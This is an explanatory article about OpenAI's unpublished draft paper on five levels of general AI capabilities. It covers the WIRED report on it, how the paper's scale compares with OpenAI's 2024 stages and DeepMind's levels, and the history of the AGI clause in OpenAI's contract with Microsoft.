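# OpenAI's unpublished paper "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities"

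## OpenAI, Microsoft and the WIRED report of June 2025

"Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" is a research paper that OpenAI staff drafted in 2024 and the company has not released. It sorts AI systems into five grades of ability. The paper's existence became public on 27 June 2025, when WIRED reported that people inside OpenAI had given the company's partnership with Microsoft as one reason to hold the paper back. OpenAI denied that the partnership was a reason.

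OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft could affect a research paper because their contract attached financial consequences to a declaration that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means roughly AI of broadly human ability or better, but people set the threshold in different places. If OpenAI endorsed a detailed account of the steps towards general ability, outsiders could compare any later declaration with that account.

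### A nonprofit with a definition of AGI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged donations. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. A nonprofit seemed better placed to do that because it had no shareholders to pay. The founders also said they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish.

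The charter followed in April 2018. It gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI in passing as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI needed a definition because several of the charter's promises can't be kept or checked without some idea of what AGI is. The company promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

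The charter definition is fine as a statement of purpose but too vague to serve as a test. It doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured in jobs, hours or wages, whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, or who decides. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that two companies signing an agreement that depends on when AGI arrives need something more concrete.

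OpenAI has also described its goal in different ways. The 2015 announcement looked ahead to human performance on virtually every intellectual task, including many that nobody pays for. Early in 2019, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, repeated the charter definition almost word for word. A few months later, in an announcement Brockman signed, OpenAI (2019) described an AGI as a system that could master a field to world-expert level and master more fields than any one human. On most readings, that is a much higher standard. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, "For me personally, I do think we're there", without naming a definition or a test.

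The charter also said that OpenAI expected to publish less in the traditional way because of safety and security concerns, but that it expected sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. A paper proposing common grades for AI capabilities seems to be the kind of research OpenAI meant to keep sharing, so the fact that it was not published calls for some explanation.

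### Microsoft's investments and what they bought

By 2019 OpenAI wanted more capital, mainly for computing power, so it set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI promised anything above that to the nonprofit. In July of that year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the for-profit arm, as Fortune reported at the time. Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz.

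In return Microsoft got a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue.

Microsoft bought a licence to build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell them on to customers. OpenAI reasoned in 2019 that building a product, the obvious way to cover its costs, "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early text-writing model, according to GeekWire's list of milestones from court testimony.

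In a revenue share, one company pays the other a percentage of its sales. For years, OpenAI and Microsoft each made such payments to the other. According to the companies' statements, which Willison collected, Microsoft's payments to OpenAI ended under a new agreement in April 2026, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

The contract's details mattered because the sums were large. In testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 had set a target of $92 billion in returns on its early investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

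The phrase "pre-AGI" in the 2019 announcement suggested a limit on what Microsoft was getting. Under what became known as the contract's AGI clause, Microsoft's rights would shrink once OpenAI declared AGI. The decision lay with OpenAI's own board, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explained in 2025. Microsoft had therefore spent some $13 billion on rights that depended in part on its partner's judgment. According to a report in The Information that Willison quoted, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

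### Why the contract was open in June 2025

OpenAI spent most of 2025 trying to change its corporate form again. It wanted to turn its capped for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. This required Microsoft's consent, so Microsoft had a chance to reopen terms it disliked, and OpenAI had a reason to look for leverage of its own.

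The talks lasted nearly a year and reportedly caused significant tension between the two companies. Fortune (2025) called them the main obstacle to the restructuring. They ended on 28 October 2025. Under the present arrangement, which OpenAI's *Our structure* dates from that day, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion at the time, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reach AGI. The deal also freed OpenAI from earlier limits on its fundraising, as ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* noted.

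When WIRED published its report in June 2025, the AGI clause was still in force, Microsoft wanted it removed, and OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval.

### The WIRED story

In "OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations", Kylie Robison reported on a debate inside OpenAI in late 2024 over whether to publish the draft paper. People familiar with the matter told Robison that the paper contained specific assertions about future AI capabilities that could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, a possible point of leverage in the talks with Microsoft. The paper seemed close to finished, as OpenAI had hired a copy editor and produced visuals for a blog post to announce it. Several sources said that colleagues had cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to wait. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsay McCallum, told WIRED it was "not accurate" to suggest that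 the company had held the ideas back to protect the partnership, and another source said the paper had fallen short of technical standards. Robison also cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft was considering walking away from the talks, and a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had discussed invoking the AGI clause on the strength of an AI coding agent and publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The legal-technology blog eDiscovery Today published a close summary of Robison's article on 1 July, titled *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift*.

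Some accounts date the story to July 2025, probably because WIRED ran a column by Steven Levy about the AGI clause that month. Robison's article came first, on 27 June.

### What the evidence consists of

WIRED saw a version of the paper dated September 2024 and quoted its definitions of two of the five levels. These quotations are the firmest evidence, and they put the paper's existence and a little of its wording beyond reasonable doubt, but most of the text remains unknown. The copy editor was working on the paper late that year, and nothing public shows how much the September text had changed by then.

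The account of the internal debate is weaker because it depends on people who spoke anonymously, without permission to talk to the press. Readers cannot tell how many there were, how senior they were, or whether any of them took part in the decision. They also disagreed. More than one pointed to Microsoft as the reason, and another to the quality of the work. Only McCallum, an OpenAI spokesperson, spoke under their own name. In the denial as eDiscovery Today reproduced it, McCallum rejected a motive but did not dispute that the paper existed or that OpenAI had kept it unpublished.

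Retellings of the WIRED story are not additional evidence, since they depend on the same sources. Older, independent evidence comes from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, who resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. In a public post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage called AGI "an overloaded phrase" that encourages people to think in terms of a single yes-or-no threshold. Brundage wrote that the team had lately been "fleshing out the 'levels of AI' framework" and hoped to publish a related paper with OpenAI "before long".

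The paper Brundage mentioned was very probably "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" or a closely related draft. It was on the same subject, and he was writing about a month after the date on the version WIRED saw, shortly before or during the debate that Robison's sources described. His post also predates the WIRED story by eight months, so it can't be attributed to the contract dispute that was in the news by mid-2025. Brundage thanked Altman, among others, for comments on earlier versions of the post, which suggests that the company's leadership knew about the hope of publishing the paper. The post does not prove that the two papers are the same, because Brundage gave no title and named no authors.

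Brundage's post said only that the team was developing the five-level framework further. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* reported that he claimed an instrumental role in creating the scale, which OpenAI had shown its staff in July 2024 and which Quartz and others had covered. Brundage also complained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that "the constraints have become too much". Fortune (2024) reported this alongside an earlier episode in which Altman had rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. There was therefore friction at OpenAI over what its people could publish, with no obvious connection to Microsoft. But Brundage did not mention Microsoft or connect his complaint to the levels paper. He called some constraints reasonable and still expected this work to come out.

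When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other groups. If Brundage's "related paper" was the draft paper, OpenAI broke up the team behind the paper's framework in the same season that it was deciding what to do with the paper.

The best chance of learning more about the paper came with Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning their commitment to remain a nonprofit and Microsoft of aiding them. At the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, internal Microsoft documents became public and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, and the claim against Microsoft also failed, Fortune (2026) reported. Coverage of the trial centred on the investments and the nonprofit's mission. The trial is not known to have produced a copy of the draft paper or any message about whether to publish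 it.

No later report or former employee has publicly named the paper's authors or added to the text that WIRED quoted. Brundage comes closest to being a named contributor.

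## What the five levels say, and how they relate to the 2024 scale

OpenAI has drawn up two five-level scales of AI capability. It showed one to its staff in July 2024, and the press published it within days. The other is in the draft paper, and only two of its five definitions are public. Judging by the public definitions, the two scales measure different things, though they are easy to confuse because both number their levels from 1 to 5.

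### The 2024 stages

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI put the 2024 stages together, and the company presented them at an all-hands meeting on 9 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, OpenAI considered the scale a work in progress. It planned to show the scale to investors and others outside the company, and might change it after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

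OpenAI's document gave each stage a name and a short definition, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed. Bloomberg's descriptions are more detailed and in places stricter.

Stage 1, Chatbots, is "AI with conversational language", which anyone could already use in 2024. Stage 2, Reasoners, is "human-level problem-solving". Bloomberg explained this as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.

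The document describes stage 3, Agents, as "systems that can take actions", but in Bloomberg's account an Agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. A program that books one restaurant table meets the document's definition but not Bloomberg's. Bloomberg's account is also more demanding at stage 4, Innovators, where it describes AI that comes up with innovations itself, while the document describes "AI that can aid in invention". Stage 5, Organizations, is AI that can do the work of an organisation, and neither version specifies what kind of organisation or how well it has to run.

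OpenAI told its staff that it was at stage 1 and about to reach stage 2. At the same meeting, its leaders demonstrated a research project involving its GPT-4 language model. The company thought the project showed some human-like reasoning.

The scale has no entry for AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at stage 4, stage 5, or an unannounced sixth stage, and suggested that the vagueness might be deliberate. Axios worried that AI companies might only be replacing one vague term with several, since "human-level problem-solving" is not obviously easier to define than AGI.

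### What is known of the draft paper's levels

The draft paper "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" defines its levels by the tasks a system can do. According to WIRED, a Level 1 system uses language fluently and can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner, and a Level 2 system can do more advanced tasks, including some that would take a trained expert an hour.

The draft deliberately did not define AGI, on the grounds that the term is vague and binary, although what it describes comes in degrees. The title also avoids the term, referring instead to "General AI Capabilities". Some retellings missed this, including TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, which described a paper defining "Five Levels of AGI". The draft also predicted how advancing AI would affect education, jobs, science and politics, but the details are not public.

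The wording of Levels 3, 4 and 5 is not public either. Brundage's remark that his team was "fleshing out" the existing framework gives some reason to expect them to resemble the 2024 scale's Agents, Innovators and Organizations, but the two public levels don't match their 2024 counterparts exactly. Level 1 is roughly a chatbot, though the draft adds a standard of work and a breadth of tasks. Level 2 differs more. A Reasoner can solve problems unaided, however long or short they are, while a Level 2 system can do work of a certain difficulty and length, whether or not the work involves much reasoning. A system that reconciled a company's accounts by running the right software might therefore reach Level 2 without being a Reasoner. If OpenAI's staff changed the second level that much, they may have changed the higher ones as well.

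### Google DeepMind's levels

The obvious comparison is a scale from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published ten months before the date on WIRED's copy of the draft. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI. They then proposed grading AI systems by performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how many kinds of task it can do that well.

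Separating performance from generality lets the scale classify systems that excel at one task. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as Superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT in 2023 was general but only at the lowest level above "No AI", which Morris and colleagues call Emerging.

Above Emerging, a system is compared with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. To be rated at a level overall, a general system must meet that level's standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

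| Level | OpenAI's 2024 stages | OpenAI's draft paper | DeepMind's levels for general systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots: conversational language | Fluent language; a wide range of tasks at a beginner's standard or better | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving | More advanced tasks, including some that take a trained expert an hour | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
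| 3 | Agents: can take actions | Not public | Expert: at least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Innovators: can aid in invention | Not public | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Organizations: can do the work of an organisation | Not public | Superhuman: better than everyone |

The draft's Level 1 is much closer to DeepMind's Emerging level than to OpenAI's own Chatbots level. Both describe a broadly capable system that performs about as well as people with little skill, or somewhat better. There is no report that OpenAI's staff borrowed the idea, and two groups describing the same generation of chatbots could easily have arrived at similar words. The scales are also less alike at Level 2, where DeepMind ranks a system among skilled adults and the draft refers to the time an expert would need.

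DeepMind's scale differs from both of OpenAI's in how it uses the word AGI. Morris and colleagues kept the term and showed where other people's definitions would fall on their scale. They thought Competent was probably the best match for many existing definitions, and that the charter definition better fitted Exceptional, two levels higher. Two people using their scale may therefore agree entirely about what a system can do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

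### Whether the stages form a single scale

It is doubtful whether the 2024 stages are levels. On a true scale of ability, a system at one level has also passed the levels below it, but nothing guarantees this for the stages. Many people could spend several days running errands for somebody, as an Agent should, without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate, as a Reasoner should. Many small firms get by without employing anyone who has a doctorate or has ever invented anything, so an AI system might do the work of such a firm, and reach stage 5, without being an Innovator or even a Reasoner. If so, the names describe different uses of AI, and the numbers are only a guess about which will come first.

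Altman more or less accepted the point about order. In a 2024 interview with Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for its podcast *How To Build The Future*, he introduced the levels as "our best guess roughly of the order of things". Tan had earlier described a hackathon at which a start-up used OpenAI's o1 model to redesign an aircraft wing section step by step, from a shape that would not fly to one with competitive lift. Tan said that this sounded like level 4. Altman replied that he had expected the step from Agents to Innovators to need substantial new ideas, but that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that creative use of existing models could produce a great deal of innovation. By Altman's own account, OpenAI had only recently reached level 2, so something like level 4 was appearing before level 3.

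If the stages are read only as a forecast, they lack most of what people want from a scale, because knowing that a system is at stage 4 doesn't let anyone infer what else it can do. A defender could fairly say that the stages were only ever a forecast, and that a forecast can be useful without supporting such inferences.

The draft's wording answers part of the objection. Levels 1 and 2 both concern the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and a system that can do an hour of an expert's work would probably manage a beginner's work too. But AI systems have uneven abilities, and Level 2 requires only "some" hour-long tasks, so a system could write software for an hour like an expert and still be worse than a beginner at planning a meeting. DeepMind's rule about most tasks guards against this, but the draft's public wording has no such rule. The definitions also switch measures, from the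 standard of the work at Level 1 to the expert's time at Level 2. Nobody outside OpenAI has published the text that would show whether the draft dealt with these problems elsewhere, or whether its top three levels went back to naming kinds of system.

### How Altman used the levels in public

In the Y Combinator interview, Altman said OpenAI had made the 2024 scale because AGI had become a "badly overloaded word" that people used for all kinds of things. He said OpenAI thought it had reached the second of the five stages earlier that year with o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. He described an Innovator as something like a scientist, able to explore a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period, and called the Organizations stage "slightly amorphous".

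He made the same argument elsewhere that November. At a FinRegLab symposium, he said that OpenAI now tried to use the levels instead of asking whether something was AGI, because the yes-or-no question had become "too coarse as we get closer", as Newsio (2025) quoted him. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg News that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. That was true even of the lowest level, because one of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed came from two researchers who argued that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI.

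At a Snowflake conference on 2 June 2025, Altman said that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", and that even one person will often define the term in different ways, as AI Magazine (2025) reported. When the WIRED story came out less than four weeks later, OpenAI was still negotiating over a contract in which the question mattered a great deal. At the same conference, Altman predicted that within a year, in some limited cases, agents would start to help people discover new knowledge, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025). His description is close to the document's definition of an Innovator.

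These remarks all concern the 2024 stages, and Altman is not known to have discussed the draft paper's definitions in public. They do show that leaving AGI undefined, as the draft does, was not a dissident position inside OpenAI. Altman, the chief executive, was making nearly the same case to audiences in late 2024, while the company was deciding whether to publish the paper.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly placed any of its 2026 models on either scale. In September 2026, Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra that "we're there", which answered the yes-or-no question the levels were meant to replace.

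### Placing the systems of late 2026

The draft's Level 2 is the easiest definition to check, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something very close to it. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

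Level 2 requires models to do only some tasks that take an expert an hour. The best models met that part of the definition by March 2025 at the latest, and they now far exceed it. But it is impossible to tell whether they are at Level 2, 3, 4 or 5, because the definition of Level 3 is not public.

The 27-hour figure is not exact, but its errors are too small to change this result. METR treats the human time for each task as known, although it is an estimate from a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could lower the 27-hour figure to almost 12 hours.

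A scale with levels at regular intervals of task length would not measure ability in regular steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

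Results on test tasks may also overstate what the systems can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios can't simply be applied to the 27 hours, which assume a 50% success rate. But they suggest that a level based on an expert's hours would need to specify whose work counts and how often the system must succeed.

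The same generation of systems appears to rank higher on the 2024 scale. These systems clearly take actions, so they meet the document's short definition of Agents. On checkable tasks, they arguably also meet Bloomberg's longer description if the user can accept failure half the time, because twenty-seven hours of skilled work is more than three working days.

They also have a good claim to be Innovators, since they have done more than aid in invention. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of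 black holes.

Altman's idea of an Innovator as a scientist is harder to satisfy. A disproof settles a question someone else posed, and mathematicians can check it. Scientists also have to decide which questions are worth asking. METR has begun to test that kind of judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models were still "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

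Stage 5 still looks some way off. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%. Both fall short of the professional standard on most projects, and an organisation with that record would not keep many clients. However, the index is an imperfect guide to Stage 5 because it tests separate projects, not the coordination and continuing responsibilities that make up much of an organisation's work.

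The index is a better guide to DeepMind's levels, on which the same systems get their lowest rating. A Competent general system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and neither model matches the professional on most of the index's projects. Claude Fable 5.2 may be closer to Competent than its score suggests. A median freelancer compared with another freelancer would presumably do as well or better only a little more than half the time, so the threshold is nearer 50% than 100%. Freelance projects are also a narrow sample of cognitive tasks. Although a proof that had eluded mathematicians for eighty years is superhuman work on that one problem, the fairest rating on this evidence is Emerging, approaching Competent.

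Systems from the same year can therefore be at stage 4 of 5 on OpenAI's 2024 scale, at Level 2 or above in the draft paper, and still at Level 1 of 5 on DeepMind's scale. Much of the difference arises because the 2024 stages and the draft's Level 2 depend on what a system can sometimes do, so one impressive result can be enough. DeepMind's levels and the charter definition, with its "most economically valuable work", require ability across most tasks.

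## The AGI clause: how it worked and how it ended

OpenAI's 36-page contract with Microsoft from 2019 repeats the charter definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, an item in The Verge's coverage of Musk's lawsuit. The contract was released as a trial exhibit in early May 2026, which Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge, place a little over a week before closing arguments. The companies had given up the AGI clause before the release.

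The contract defines AGI almost as the charter does, but it refers to "a system" where the charter refers to "systems". Under the charter, a collection of specialised programs might count as AGI if together they outperformed people at most work. Read literally, the contract requires a single system to do so. The drafters may have meant nothing by the change, but it would have mattered to anyone who wanted to declare AGI because of a program that only writes code.

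### Who could declare AGI, and what Microsoft would lose

The definition was loose, so a lot depended on who applied it. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI stated publicly that its board would make the final decision on when the company had attained AGI. It also stated that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology that preceded AGI.

Otherwise Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Accounts differ on how much of that access a declaration would have ended. Willison describes the clause as making Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void", which sounds like all of them. OpenAI said Microsoft would lose the AGI, and presumably anything built after it, but keep the older models. OpenAI's account is more likely to be right,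 since it was a party to the contract. Even that narrower loss would have been serious, because Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models, and customers won't pay for an old model for long if a competitor sells a better one.

WIRED reported in 2025 that the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself, so it could not prepare a replacement for OpenAI's. OpenAI (2025) indirectly confirmed some such restriction when it announced that October, as one of several changes, that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". The two terms were much harsher together than either was alone, because Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's AGI after years of not being allowed to build its own.

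According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about agreeing to the provision in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft would lose nothing if the clause never took effect, and the clause let OpenAI tell its supporters that no investor would own AGI.

### Sufficient AGI

By 2023 the possibility looked less remote, and the companies added the profit test of about $100 billion, which WIRED's sources called "sufficient AGI".

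In the passage that Willison quotes, The Information explained that $100 billion was the most profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive in total. It cited documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Because these returns were capped, OpenAI could pay the investors in full if it had a system able to generate that amount. They would then have no further claim on the profits, and OpenAI could keep the technology from them without breaking its promise about their returns.

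Willison also quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine that follows the same logic. In Levine's story, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, and its board sends the investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to benefiting humanity. The investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to this.

Most of the $100 billion may have been Microsoft's, since in early 2023 the company was aiming for a return of $92 billion. This is only a guess, because Bloomberg, which reported that target, did not connect it with sufficient AGI, and Microsoft could have been planning for a return below its cap or hoping for one from other sources.

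The real contract was less favorable to investors than the one in Levine's story, because the test was the capacity to earn the money, even if OpenAI had not yet earned it. Microsoft could have lost access to new models while most of its return was still a forecast. It was protected by a requirement that it agree OpenAI had met the standard, though it could not unreasonably refuse.

It is hard to judge how much protection this gave. Past profits can be checked in the accounts, but any estimate of what a system could earn depends on assumptions about prices, competitors and years of future demand. Microsoft could probably have found a reasonable objection to almost any forecast of $100 billion. But the longer it objected, the more likely it was that a court would have to decide what "unreasonably" meant.

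The test made sense as a way to settle what OpenAI owed its investors, but it was a poor measure of whether AGI had arrived. A popular product of quite limited ability might be capable of earning $100 billion over its lifetime. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything might earn little if several rivals with equally good systems drove the price down.

### Could the board act alone?

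WIRED published two accounts of the clause within weeks of each other, and they conflict on whether a declaration by OpenAI's board was enough to cut Microsoft off from AGI. A source told Robison that a declaration under the charter definition would be enough. Levy wrote in a July column that OpenAI had to meet two tests, the board's determination and sufficient AGI, before it could withhold its models.

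The trial exhibit does not resolve this, because coverage of it quoted the definition of AGI but not the procedure for declaring it. Even the 2019 procedure would not be enough, because the companies added the concept of sufficient AGI in 2023, in an agreement that The Information described in 2024 as undisclosed. The lawyers at the trial also had little reason to argue about the clause. Musk's case was about breach of a charitable trust, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case". The Information, in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, described AGI as ever-present at the trial but not directly discussed.

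Some of the reporting supports Robison's source. OpenAI's public account of its structure mentioned only the board, and so did The Information's summary of the risk to Microsoft during the 2025 talks. But both were short descriptions of a long contract, and OpenAI's had no need to mention a confidential amendment. The wording of the 2024 report supports Levy. It said AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems with the required earning power, which on its face makes the profit test necessary.

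Levy's version also fits better with Microsoft's investment of a further $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft would have gained very little from a second test, with a right to withhold agreement, if OpenAI's board could ignore that test and declare AGI under the first.

Both accounts could be true if the tests had different effects. For example, a board declaration might have removed only the AGI system from Microsoft's licence, while sufficient AGI released OpenAI from its wider obligations. Nobody has reported such a division, and confirming it would require the text of the 2023 agreement. On the evidence available, Levy's account is somewhat more likely to describe the contract as it stood in 2025.

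### The dispute of 2025

The force of OpenAI's threat to invoke the clause depended on who could declare AGI. By mid-2025, Microsoft wanted the clause removed, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had discussed invoking it based on an AI coding agent.

On the merits, such a declaration would have been weak, because writing software doesn't make up most of the valuable work people do. Even on METR's mostly software tasks, the best public models in March 2025 had a time horizon of only about an hour. OpenAI may have had something better in-house, but it would still have had to rely on a prediction that a system good at programming could soon do everything else.

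If the board could act alone, the weakness of the argument would not have mattered much, at least at first, because OpenAI could have withheld its next model and left Microsoft to sue. If Levy was right, the declaration would have achieved nothing until OpenAI had also shown that it could earn about $100 billion and obtained Microsoft's agreement. OpenAI would then have been threatening mainly a long and public lawsuit, which still gave it some leverage in a negotiation because Microsoft's customers would have noticed.

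Microsoft had a clear reason to want the clause removed. The risk it accepted in 2019 had seemed remote but was now real, and a large part of its product line was exposed, with several years left on its licence.

OpenAI had two reasons to keep the clause. It needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and the clause was one of the few things it could offer to give up in return. The clause also served OpenAI's founding purpose as a nonprofit, because a promise that AGI would benefit everyone was harder to believe if one company had a licence to it. However, OpenAI could not use the clause aggressively without endangering the restructuring, since Microsoft could respond to a declaration of AGI by refusing its consent. Microsoft also needed OpenAI's agreement, and either company could seriously harm the other.

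### October 2025: an expert panel

The agreement of 28 October 2025 kept the clause but removed most of its risk to Microsoft. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration before OpenAI was free of its main obligations. The announcement did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them, or give the definition they were to apply.

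Most importantly, Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This reversed the original agreement, which excluded only AGI from Microsoft's rights. AGI would still change some terms, but fewer than before.

| Microsoft's right | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive | Continues through 2032, without exclusivity |
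| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software (the API) | Only through Azure | Azure loses its exclusivity |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | Available through 2030 at the latest | Not available |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Continues | Ends |

The announcement explicitly tied the last two changes to the panel's verification. For the first two, it said only "until" AGI and did not specify whether a declaration was enough.

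The research rights may have mattered more than they seem to. The companies defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and their examples included models intended only for internal use. Microsoft kept its rights to model architecture, several kinds of code, and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. But if OpenAI built an AGI and used it only internally, then on the plainest reading that system would count as research, and Microsoft would lose access to it once the panel had verified it.

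Microsoft was also free to pursue AGI, alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. OpenAI described these as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they were unlikely to limit Microsoft soon. In return, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and release certain models for anyone to download. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services.

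OpenAI still had a strong financial motive to declare AGI, because verification would end its revenue-share payments. The best argument for the panel is that neither OpenAI's board nor Microsoft was a neutral judge of whether AGI had arrived, since billions of dollars in payments from OpenAI to Microsoft depended on the answer.

### February and April 2026: the end of the clause

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, a rival of Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed, but the companies did not repeat the definition.

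The statement also showed how much the other terms now constrained OpenAI. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models, broadly those in which the model keeps no memory between requests. Even stateless calls arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon would have to run in Microsoft's data centres. The revenue share also covered income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

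Two months later the companies rewrote these terms in an amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

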